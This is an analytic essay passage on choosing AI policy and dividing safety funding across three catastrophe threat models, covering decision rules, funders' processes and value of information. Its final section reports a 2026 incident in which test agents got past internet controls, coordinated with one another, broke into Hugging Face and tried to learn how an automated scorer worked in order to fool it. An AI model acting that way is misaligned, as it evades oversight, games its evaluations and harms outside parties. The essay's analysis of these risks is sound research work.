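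The case for the mixed policy doesn't depend much on her exact credences. If *s* is her credence in a power seizure, restriction has an expected loss of 2 + 8*s*, which is below the mixed policy's 4 only when *s* is less than 25 per cent. Diffusion can beat the mixed policy only when *s* is above two-thirds. Between those two values, she should choose the mixed policy, however she divides the rest of her credence between takeover and misuse.

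Her estimate of how well the mixed policy works matters more. If the mixed policy's loss were 5 under each threat model instead of 4, restriction would have the lower expected loss. Real proposals give some idea of how hard it might be to keep that loss down. The Forethought note on a single Western project suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and legally limiting the project's right to lobby or buy into media companies. It also raises the problem that a project with huge amounts of power might ignore such limits.

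The Forethought proposal for an international project relies on other governments to enforce the limits. Its nine founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and each country's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds. The other members could still shut the project down if an American government tried to take it over, provided the switches worked. According to the note, the United States might refuse to accept the switches.

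### When credences are too shaky to use as single numbers

The researcher has no good way to tell whether her credence in a power seizure should be 35 or 45 per cent. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that she may not need to settle on one number. She can instead represent her beliefs with a set of probability distributions, ruling out a way of weighing the evidence only when she has reason to. Under a rule called maximality, she prefers one policy to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

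Suppose that her credence in a power seizure could be anything from 30 to 40 per cent, and that she divides the rest between takeover and misuse in the ratio 40 to 25. The mixed policy is then best throughout the range. But if she widens the range to between 20 and 50 per cent, the rule no longer selects one policy:

| Policy | Expected loss at 20 per cent | Expected loss at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
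| Restrict | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Diffuse | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Mixed | 4.0 | 4.0 |

She can reject diffusion, because the mixed policy is better across the whole range, but she can't choose between the mixed policy and restriction, because each is better in part of it. If there were no mixed policy, she couldn't choose between restriction and diffusion either.

This indecision is the method's main drawback, and a little more evidence may not resolve it. The essay's example is someone who has no idea whether a pause in AI development would do more good than harm. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or restrain only the careful developers. If an open letter in favour of a pause grew from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, she could reasonably remain undecided. The essay suggests choosing among the remaining options for other reasons, such as moral limits on how people may treat others. That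 may help a person with firm moral views, but a government whose citizens disagree about those limits would still be unable to choose.

The ends of the range are also arbitrary. Someone who distrusts 35 per cent has little reason to trust 20 or 50. The essay accepts this but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number.

Minimax regret avoids the indecision by ignoring credences. Under this rule, a person works out the largest regret each policy could have and chooses the policy with the smallest. In the example, that is the mixed policy or, if there isn't one, diffusion. But ignoring credences can lead to bad choices. If her credence in a power seizure fell to 1 per cent, she would still choose diffusion over restriction, even though the expected loss would be about 8.3 for diffusion and 2.1 for restriction.

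Minimax regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose there is no mixed policy, and someone proposes a worldwide ban on advanced AI, enforced by an authority with sweeping powers. The ban's loss is 0 under takeover or misuse, but 15 under power seizure. Neither test would select it, since its expected loss is 5.25 and its largest regret is 13. But because its loss under misuse is 0, adding it to the list raises the regret of diffusion there from 7 to 9, while the largest regret of restriction stays at 8. Under minimax regret, the researcher should now choose restriction instead of diffusion, even though she rejects the ban. A lobbyist who understood the rule could therefore get the policy he wants by proposing a worse one.

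She can reduce the first problem by calculating regret over her range of credences instead of assuming each threat model is certain. For credences between 20 and 50 per cent, restriction is never more than about 0.8 worse than diffusion in expected loss, while diffusion can be about 3.5 worse than restriction. She should therefore choose restriction if those are her only two options, but the mixed policy if it is available, because it is never more than 0.4 worse than the best option.

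Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation for long-range planning, starts from the policies instead of the probabilities. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures, look for conditions in which it fails, and then try to repair it. The researcher might decide to accept a loss of up to 5, a limit that only the mixed policy meets under all three threat models. She would then look for ways its loss could exceed 4. For example, developers might hire away the inspectors, or a "weak" model might become dangerous after someone retrained it. This seems the most useful of the three methods while people are still designing a policy, but someone still has to decide which futures to simulate and what loss is acceptable. Raising the limit to 9 would also admit diffusion, while lowering it to 3 would rule out every policy.

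### Resilience as a policy for disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think expected losses can guide AI policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but we have neither a record of AI catastrophes nor a precise model of them. It's also uncertain whether a policy would help or harm. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

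Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. The aim is resilience, a society's capacity to deal with shocks and limit the damage. Governments could protect whistleblowers, require developers to report serious incidents, and help software companies use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They could also build early warning systems and hire more people who understand AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies because they expect them to help whatever happens with AI.

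Their argument is less convincing on open models. Although they concede the danger, they recommend cautiously promoting competition and open releases for now, while preparing to change course. This seems to fail their own test of robustness, since these measures could do harm if their view of AI is wrong. They could reply that restriction fails too, because it concentrates the market and leaves society exposed if the weights leak. That is fair, but then robustness doesn't settle the question, and they have chosen the policy their own view of AI favours.

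Kapoor and Narayanan return to restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects will be slow, but thinks its dangers are unusual because they can surprise even its developers. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some systems. They object that AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, which inspectors could control to limit nuclear weapons, and that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restriction gains only a few months, they argue, governments should mainly use the time to prepare. For example, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA and pay experts to test the computer systems of hospitals and power grids.

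A supporter of restriction can accept the figure and still reject the conclusion, because the two sides fear different catastrophes. A few months make little difference if the danger is a slow spread of tools that criminals can use, but they could matter enormously if AI systems are rapidly improving themselves and the developer needs time to check that they are safe. Forethought's international project is meant for the second situation.

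Resilience also requires a lot of competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the United States has underinvested in resilience, and that building it would require legislators and many agencies to work together. A country that opened up its AI models first and never paid for the defences would have diffusion without resilience.

Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI "deeply wrong" but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI is exceptionally powerful, slowing down defenders while adversaries speed up is especially dangerous. People who disagree about the threat may therefore still agree on a policy.

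### Survival stories and the use of accidents

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne approach the disagreement by asking how humanity might survive rather than how AI might destroy it. Scientific obstacles might prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If powerful systems are built, they might have no goals that lead them to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable the systems that have such goals.

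Each of these stories supports a different plan. If scientific barriers will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, safety researchers should work on lesser harms such as misinformation. If survival depends on the systems' goals, people should invest in alignment research, and perhaps also treat AI systems well and give them rights, so that they have less reason to fight us. If survival depends on oversight, the priority is building tools to detect and shut down dangerous systems.

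The conflict arises over bans, because the three philosophers think a serious accident is one of the most plausible routes to a ban, but much safety research aims to prevent accidents. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology hadn't stopped it. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

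On one of their illustrative estimates, each story has a 50 per cent chance of coming true if the earlier ones fail, so the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. Suppose a safety technology lowers the chance of a ban from 50 to 40 per cent but raises the chance of successful oversight from 50 to 60 per cent. The chance of destruction is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 per cent, so the technology is still worth having. It would do more harm than good only if it raised the chance of oversight to less than about 58 per cent. This calculation leaves out the people the technology saves from the accident itself.

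Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or a near miss into support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they think the strategy gives some reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident over licensing their products beforehand, because licensing is more likely to prevent the accident. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who enforced safety rules weakly in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims as a mere means to save others. The objection doesn't apply to a regulator who does her best to prevent accidents but has a bill ready in case one happens.

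### Precaution and the size of a decision

Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle can't settle which policy to choose. Roughly, the principle is that decision-makers should not choose policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm, but what it rules out depends on how many decisions they consider at once. Suppose that each new AI system adds a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that the principle forbids anything above 5 per cent. A regulator who considers one system at a time will approve every one. But 100 such systems together carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent, so a regulator who considers them as a group will reject them. Vredenburgh concludes that robustness can't settle the matter either, because no answer is right for both ways of counting. She expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

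Cappelen and colleagues reply that this describes politics accurately but is not a flaw in the principle. Development gets harder to stop each year as businesses and governments come to depend on AI, and a careful decision-maker would count that as part of the risk. The accumulated risk must also cross the limit at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when. A regulator could set a limit on the total risk from all future systems and stop development when it was reached. But she would need to estimate the risk from each system, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can do.

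Precaution helps even less when both policies are dangerous, because a principle that forbids serious risks would forbid both. In the running example, restriction has a 35 per cent chance of a loss of 10, and diffusion has a 65 per cent chance of a loss of 8 or 9.

### Keeping options open

When people can't agree on a policy, they often look for one they can reverse. This appears to favour restriction, because a government can publish a model's weights after keeping them secret, but can't recall them once they are public.

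The argument assumes that whoever controls the restricted project will be willing to give up control. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, if AI progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the whole world. It might share its power, for example by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice. So restriction may be easy to reverse if the danger is a takeover or a misuse attack, but impossible if the danger is a power seizure.

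Suppose the researcher restricts AI now and plans to switch to diffusion if she learns that the real danger is a power seizure. Let *r* be the probability that she finds out and switches in time, in which case she loses 2 instead of 10. Her expected loss is then 4.8 − 2.8*r*, which is lower than the mixed policy's 4 if *r* is above about 29 per cent. If she starts with diffusion and plans to switch to restriction, the probability of switching in time has to exceed about 52 per cent to beat the mixed policy. So on these numbers, restriction needs less reversibility to be worth trying first. But it may not be even that reversible, because the people she would be trying to take power from would have to approve the switch.

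Designers can try to make a policy easier to reverse. The draft treaty for Forethought's international project sets up only an interim arrangement, which members must replace within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. A deadline like this is useful as long as the other members can still enforce it.

*Should you go with your best guess?* discusses the objection that even delaying a decision is "part of the bet". If a government waits five years for better evidence while companies keep building stronger systems, it is betting that AI won't take over or become too deeply embedded to remove in that time. If one company is pulling ahead of the others, the government is also betting that the company's leaders won't use their advantage to seize power. Pausing development is a bet too, because the extra time might help reckless developers who ignore the pause more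 than it helps safety researchers.

Delaying the release of a model's weights is much less risky when several developers have systems of about the same strength. One of them could hold back its weights for six months while software companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code. This would lower the risk of a misuse attack and do little to help anyone seize power. If only one developer has such a system, the same six months could give it a lead that nobody else can close.

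## How funders divide money among threat models

A foundation can divide its money among threat models, while a government often has to choose one AI policy. Foundations that fund work on catastrophic AI risk divide their money every year without knowing which threat model is right. Their published grants show who got the money, but rarely which catastrophe the funder hoped to prevent.

### Who pays, and how much

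Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

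The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller but publishes more about how it decides. It organises grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, up from about $24 million in 2024.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, estimates what the main funders spend on AI safety alone. The table gives its figures in millions of dollars:

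| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |

Many of these figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The forecasts for 2026 are especially uncertain. Longview's is roughly double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. Coefficient's looks too high. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year. But *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* mentions that Coefficient has promised $1 billion of its 2026 money to charities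 that GiveWell recommends, mostly in global health. If both figures are right, AI safety could get $1 billion only if farm animals, science and biosecurity got nothing.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave many researchers their first grants, closed in 2026. It had given just under $35 million in more than 820 grants since 2017. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. Governments also fund some of this work. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with more than £15 million.

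The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their systems under control and out of criminals' hands, but less reason to pay for protection against their own leaders. Counting their spending would probably make power seizure look more neglected than it does from the grants alone.

### What the grants are for

A strict way to sort grants is to count a grant towards a threat model only if the recipient works mainly on that threat. Under this rule, misuse attacks are the only clear category in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2025. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, got $1.5 million and the biosecurity group SecureBio got $754,000, together about 7 per cent of the total. Some of this work would also help in a natural pandemic.

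*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) categorised all 89 recipients from their websites and put about 29.4 million dollars, or 86 per cent of the funding, under AI. That money is much harder to divide by threat model, because nearly every grant is for "general support". The largest grant, about 2 million dollars, went to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts could inform work on any of the three threats.

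Power seizure has something close to its own category, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a Freedom Track on how to avoid "concentrations of authority". But its share depends heavily on how one counts:

| What counts as work on power seizure | Share of 2025 grants |
|---|---|
| Applications flagged for freedom only | 3 per cent |
| All applications flagged for freedom | 34 per cent |
| Everything the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended | 41 per cent |

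None of these is a good estimate. Most of the applicants who flagged freedom also flagged fairness, a track about sharing the benefits of AI. The Freedom Track's evaluators could fund any application, and they recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known mainly for its warnings about misaligned takeover.

Coefficient's grants are also hard to sort by threat model. Its $157 million for technical safety probably went mostly to work relevant to AI takeover, but monitoring an AI system can also stop criminals from misusing it. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers alignment, governance, information security and economics in one programme. A separate team handles biosecurity, so a count of AI grants misses the protective equipment and early detection that would help against an AI-designed virus.

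We also can't safely divide the 157 million by the bulletin's 400 million, because the two totals may cover different sets of grants. Coefficient made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, but the bulletin reports only 226 public grants across all of Coefficient's AI work. Takeover probably gets more philanthropic money than power seizure or misuse, but we can't tell from these records whether its share is closer to 50 or 80 per cent.

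### Buckets for worldviews

Coefficient Giving decides how much to spend on AI in total partly through worldview diversification. Its *Worldview Diversification* defines a worldview as a set of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Four worldviews guide its grants: one about global health and wellbeing, one about catastrophic risks, one about scientific progress, and one that gives weight to animals.

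A foundation can divide its money by deciding which worldviews it finds plausible, giving each a share according to how credible it seems, and then choosing grants within each share. In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grants in each share, or "bucket", by that bucket's own standards. It expected to put at least half of its capital into buckets focused on the long-term future, and about a tenth into straightforward charity.

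The main reason for using buckets is that the worldviews may have no common scale. Campaigns for better treatment of hens may do far more good per dollar than health charities if chickens' suffering counts even a little, but no good if it doesn't count. A foundation that put everything on one scale would probably spend almost all its money on one worldview.

Takeover, power seizure and misuse attack all belong to the catastrophic-risk worldview, so a threat model with 25 per cent credence doesn't get its own bucket of money. It competes with the others for the catastrophic-risk bucket and might get a large share or nothing. This seems right, since the harms from different threat models are much easier to compare than the moral claims of hens and humans.

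Diminishing returns are a better reason to fund several threat models. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, made this argument about worldviews in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews and, with a tenth of the budget each, one does 5 units of good and the others do 1 unit each. Putting the whole budget behind the best one gives 5 × 2 = 10 units, while spreading the money evenly gives 5 + 9 = 14. Concentrating is better only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

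If ten times the money does twice the good in the running example too, as Karnofsky guessed, the benefit grows as spending to the power 0.30. The best split is then about 43 per cent for takeover, 35 per cent for power seizure and 22 per cent for misuse. Putting everything on takeover would give up about 45 per cent of the possible benefit. But Karnofsky was guessing about spending in the tens of millions of dollars a year, and AI safety now gets several hundred million.

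### What fixed buckets cost

Suppose a foundation gave each threat model a fixed share of its money every year, with 25 per cent going to misuse. In the first year, another million dollars would prevent either 1 in 1,000 takeovers or 4 in 1,000 misuse attacks. In the second year, the figures are reversed. If the foundation moved a million from takeover to misuse in the first year and a million the other way in the second, it would prevent 3 more in 1,000 of each than it would with fixed shares. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* calls this problem inconsistent relative values and argues that the 2018 plan suffered from it.

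As a partial answer, Open Philanthropy suggested in the plan that worldviews be treated as agents that can make deals, so that a worldview would get more money when money was especially useful to it. In the example, the takeover bucket would lend a million in the first year and get it back in the second. This works if the foundation can predict good opportunities or is willing to let its buckets go into debt.

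It also proposed an "outlier opportunities" principle. Suppose work for chickens does as much good per dollar as improving 5 human life-years. A normal health charity improves one life-year per $500, but a rare medical project would improve 2 per dollar. On a single scale, the chicken work does more good than the medical project. Under the principle, the foundation should still fund the medical project, because it is a thousand times as good as the usual options under a human-focused worldview, and funding it gives up only an ordinary amount of good under an animal-focused one.

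Funders don't need this exception when they divide money among threat models. If a misuse grant is unusually good, its expected value already reflects that. If it would still prevent fewer catastrophes than a takeover grant, it is hard to see why a funder should choose it. Coefficient accepts that diversifying will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" because it is deeply uncertain about morality, but a funder who is unsure only about which catastrophe is coming can't give that reason.

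### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides control among people instead of worldviews. In 2025 it had twelve evaluators, called recommenders. For each application, a recommender states how much good the next dollar would do and how this value falls as the grant grows. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers. Tallinn likewise states how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software then simulates delegating different amounts to each recommender, and Tallinn can adjust the resulting grants.

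In a simplified case, a recommender can direct 3 million dollars. She values the first million for an alignment group at 10, the second at 6 and the third at 3. For a biosecurity group, her values are 8, 4 and 1. The software gives the first million to alignment (10), the next to biosecurity (8) and the last to alignment (6). Each million goes where she estimates it will do the most good, so she never has to decide on a total for either cause.

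How much money a threat model with 25 per cent credence gets under this system depends on who holds that credence. If every recommender gives misuse 25 per cent, each has already allowed for that in her numbers, and misuse may get a lot of money or none. If three equally trusted recommenders are each certain of a different threat model, and one of those is misuse, it gets a third of the money. If nobody on the panel takes misuse seriously, it gets nothing.

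For someone with the running example's credences, dividing the money into equal thirds would lose between 2 and 17 per cent of the possible benefit under the return curves compared earlier. A defender of the equal split could reply that the recommender who cares about misuse may know of good grants the others have missed, and that averaging everyone's opinions would lose this knowledge.

In the fund's 2025 list, some organisations got strong support from one group of recommenders and little from another. SecureDNA got $1.42 million from the Main Track's recommenders and only $77,000 from the Freedom Track's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. If either group had controlled all the money, one of these organisations might have got much less.

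The fund also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages the values that all the recommenders assign to each grant. This favours grants with broad support. If one recommender values a grant at 9 and two value it at 0, its average is 3, so it loses to a grant that all three value at 4. The safety research group FAR AI got 676,000 of its 919,000 dollars through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, while SecureDNA and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nothing from it. Those two may still have had broad support, because giving them another dollar may have looked less useful once other recommenders had funded them.

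A track can grow beyond its planned budget, unlike a fixed allocation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $2 million to $4 million through the Freedom Track, but its recommenders directed almost $14 million. This flexibility keeps money from getting stuck in the wrong category, but it relies heavily on Tallinn's judgment of the recommenders. For 2026, the fund again planned $2 million to $4 million for the track, out of $20 million to $40 million overall.

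### Bargaining and parliaments

Karnofsky also imagined people with different values agreeing on how to use money before knowing who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with far more money than the others should fund everyone's main causes up to the point of diminishing returns. If his guess about returns is right, the rich person would achieve about half as much for her own cause, but the others would gain far more than they could achieve alone.

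Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt make this kind of agreement precise in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They imagine that each moral theory has a representative in the decision-maker's head. Let uᵢ be how good an outcome is for theory i, dᵢ what that theory gets if the talks fail, and pᵢ the credence in it. In the version they borrow from the economist John Nash, the representatives choose the outcome that maximises

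(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × (u₃ − d₃)^p₃.

Suppose each representative stands for one threat model, cares only about the money spent on that threat, and gets nothing if the representatives fail to agree. If benefits grow as spending to the power a, the product is largest when each threat model's share of the budget equals its credence, whatever a is, so misuse gets 25 per cent. This split loses at most 14 per cent of the expected benefit on the return curves compared earlier.

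The rule does limit fanaticism. A threat model with a credence of one in a million would get 100 dollars out of a budget of 100 million, however terrible the catastrophe it predicts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count resistance to fanaticism in favour of bargaining, but tentatively conclude that maximising expected value is still better.

Toby Newberry and Toby Ord instead propose a parliament in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, where each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate and vote. They favour proportional chances voting, under which an option with 35 per cent of the votes has a 35 per cent chance of winning. In the running example, the takeover and misuse delegates together hold 65 per cent of the seats, so they could pass whatever they liked under simple majority rule. Under proportional chances voting they might still lose,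 which gives them a reason to compromise.

The earlier choice between restricting AI, diffusing it and a mixed policy shows how this could work. If nobody compromises, the takeover and misuse delegates vote for restriction and the power-seizure delegates vote for diffusion. The table compares the losses each group expects from that lottery with its losses under the mixed policy:

| Delegates | Seats | Expected loss from the lottery | Loss under the mixed policy |
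|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 40 per cent | 4.10 | 4 |
| Power seizure | 35 per cent | 7.20 | 4 |
| Misuse attack | 25 per cent | 4.45 | 4 |

Everyone does better under the mixed policy, which also has the lowest expected loss, so using the parliament doesn't increase expected loss here. But the agreement is fragile, because if the mixed policy's loss were 4.2, the takeover delegates would refuse it unless the others offered them something else, such as more money for alignment research.

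Parliaments and bargaining seem more useful for a group of donors than for one undecided researcher. The researcher wants to prevent all three catastrophes and can add up the benefits, so a delegate who cares only about takeovers is an odd way to represent the researcher's prediction that a takeover might happen. Donors who are each sure of a different threat model have something to negotiate, and would often do better by funding a shared project than by each spending alone.

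### When spending doesn't match credence

Respondents to the 2020 survey gave misaligned takeover about half of their credence on average. If work on takeover received 80 per cent of today's grants, that would be only weak evidence that funders had made a mistake. The survey is old and the grants are hard to sort, but the main reason is that spending shouldn't always match credence, even when both are known.

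Other people's spending can justify a large gap between a funder's credence in a threat and the share of money it gives that threat. The donor in the earlier example did best to give nothing to work on takeover because others were already paying for it. If governments already spend enough on preventing misuse attacks, foundations may also be right not to fund that work, even if they give the threat 25 per cent credence.

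Tractability can change faster than beliefs about the threats. Coefficient more than tripled its technical safety grants in a year. It explained in its letter that better AI systems had made experiments more useful, so the work was now limited by money and people rather than by good research ideas. A funder can sensibly make such a change without becoming three times as confident in takeover.

A threat model may also get little money because few organisations work on it. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had 5 fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. A funder who thinks power seizure is 35 per cent likely might find few groups to fund today and spend her time helping people start some, so her grant totals would make her look uninterested in that threat.

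One reason to be careful with a rule that sends every dollar to the best available grant is that comparing existing applicants undervalues the work of starting new organisations. Coefficient says many of its best grants went to organisations for which it first had to find a founder, or which it practically started itself. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the field will soon lack organisations more than money.

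A close match between funding shares and credences wouldn't show that funders had divided the money well either. A funder could split its budget 40, 35 and 25 per cent to match its credences in three threats, and still spend it all on projects that do no good. To show a mistake, a critic would have to argue that moving money from one threat to another would prevent more harm. That requires estimates of severity, returns and other people's plans as well as credences.

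### A few funders and their shared advisers

On the bulletin's figures, Coefficient supplied about 74 per cent of the money in the table in 2025. If it had ignored power seizure, the other funders could have given that threat at most 26 per cent of the total, and only by funding nothing else. There is no evidence that Coefficient does ignore it, and it describes its approach to AI as "spreading our bets". The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 would lower Coefficient's share to about 56 per cent.

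More donors don't necessarily mean more independent judgment. Suppose each of five funders has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking an important threat model. If they decide independently, all five overlook it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all follow one adviser with the same 20 per cent chance, all five overlook it once in five cases. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna said that Coefficient had directed over 200 million dollars from other donors in 2025 and that more were joining all the time. Those donors may give Coefficient more money to spend without adding new opinions about how to spend it.

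The smaller funds are also connected. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others, and uses the same process as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers plan to make grants there, according to *Closing the LTFF*. An applicant who believes in an unpopular threat model could approach several funds and deal with many of the same people.

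Tallinn's fund shows that one donor can still support a variety of views. Its recommenders change each round and disagree with one another. It also offered about 9.7 million dollars of its 2025 grants as matching pledges, which recipients can collect only if they persuade outside donors to give too. Matching brings in those donors' judgment, though it favours groups that are good at raising money.

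The next large source of money may be people who became rich through AI companies. Smith cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to handle much of that money. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also said that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation choose some of the same issues.

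The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the priorities of its AI resilience programme as biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. These cover misuse attacks and misaligned takeover but not power seizure. The omission may be innocent, since a new programme can't cover everything at once. But donors whose wealth depends on an AI company have an obvious reason not to dwell on the danger that its leaders might seize power, and they could underfund work on it without any bad intentions. A foundation could guard against this by letting people with no stake in AI companies direct part of its budget.

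## Testing which threat model is right before committing to one

So far the researcher has divided money using her current credences. She could also spend some of it finding out which threat model is right.

She updates her credences by asking how likely an observation would be under each threat model. She multiplies each credence by that likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose an observation is twice as likely if the coming catastrophe is a takeover as if it is either of the others. Doubling her 40 per cent credence in takeover gives 80, 35 and 25, which add up to 140. Dividing each by 1.4 gives new credences of about 57, 25 and 18 per cent. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so 90 and 45 per cent would give the same result as 2 and 1 per cent.

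An observation that is equally likely under all three threat models doesn't change their relative probabilities. Suppose AI systems improve much faster than she expected, and that this is twice as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. If she had put the overall chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, she should raise it to about 18 per cent. But if fast progress is equally likely under all three models, she should keep her split between them at 40, 35 and 25 per cent. She then has a reason to spend more on AI risk, but not to move money from one threat to another.

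### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose the researcher can fund only one project, which halves the risk if its threat model is the true one and otherwise does nothing. If she chooses now, she should fund the takeover project, which removes 0.40 × 50 = 20 per cent of the expected risk. If she learned the truth first, she would choose the right project and remove 50 per cent. Learning the truth first therefore removes a further 30 percentage points of the expected risk, more than the 20 removed by the project she would fund now.

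Waiting reduces the project's expected benefit, because the catastrophe might come first or the project might have too little time left. If the delay reduces that benefit by a fraction *d*, she removes 50 × (1 − *d*) per cent, which is still better than 20 per cent as long as *d* is below 60 per cent.

Real tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a test identifies the true threat model 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent of the time. If she follows it, she removes 0.60 × 50 = 30 per cent, and waiting is worthwhile only if the delay destroys less than a third of the benefit. A test of this kind that is right less than about 36 per cent of the time is useless to her, because no result would be strong enough to make her switch away from takeover. Such a test may still do better than a random guess, which would be right a third of the time.

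Many tests concern only one threat model. A perfect test of whether the catastrophe would be a misuse attack is worth 12.5 points, because it changes her choice only in the 25 per cent of cases where the answer is yes. A perfect test for takeover is worth 17.5 points, because she would switch to power seizure if the answer were no.

Finding out which theory is right matters less if she can divide her budget among them. Suppose benefits grow as the square root of spending, and spending the whole budget on any one risk would halve it. The best split then already removes about 29 per cent of the risk, so learning the truth adds 21 percentage points, instead of the 30 it would add if she couldn't split the budget. She can also fund projects while the test is running and hold back only the money she might want to move.

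### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as running under reduced safeguards and acting against the goals of their assigned tasks.

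The agents seemed at first to have been stealing answers, because Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for anything that would help them pass the test. Four weeks later, two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and a scientist from Redwood Research published a different account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool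 it.

The corrected motive makes the incident somewhat stronger evidence for takeover. In most takeover stories, AI systems deceive whoever is checking them, and these agents cooperated on a large scale to deceive a checker. But they were trying to fool a program to get a passing score. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. This fits Christiano's story about systems that pursue what people can measure better than it fits a single system with a secret plan to rule the world.

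The incident also somewhat supports the rival threat models. An AI that can break into a company against its developer's wishes could probably do it for a criminal who asked. A small group planning to seize power would value the same skill, though it would have trouble using agents that ignored its instructions.

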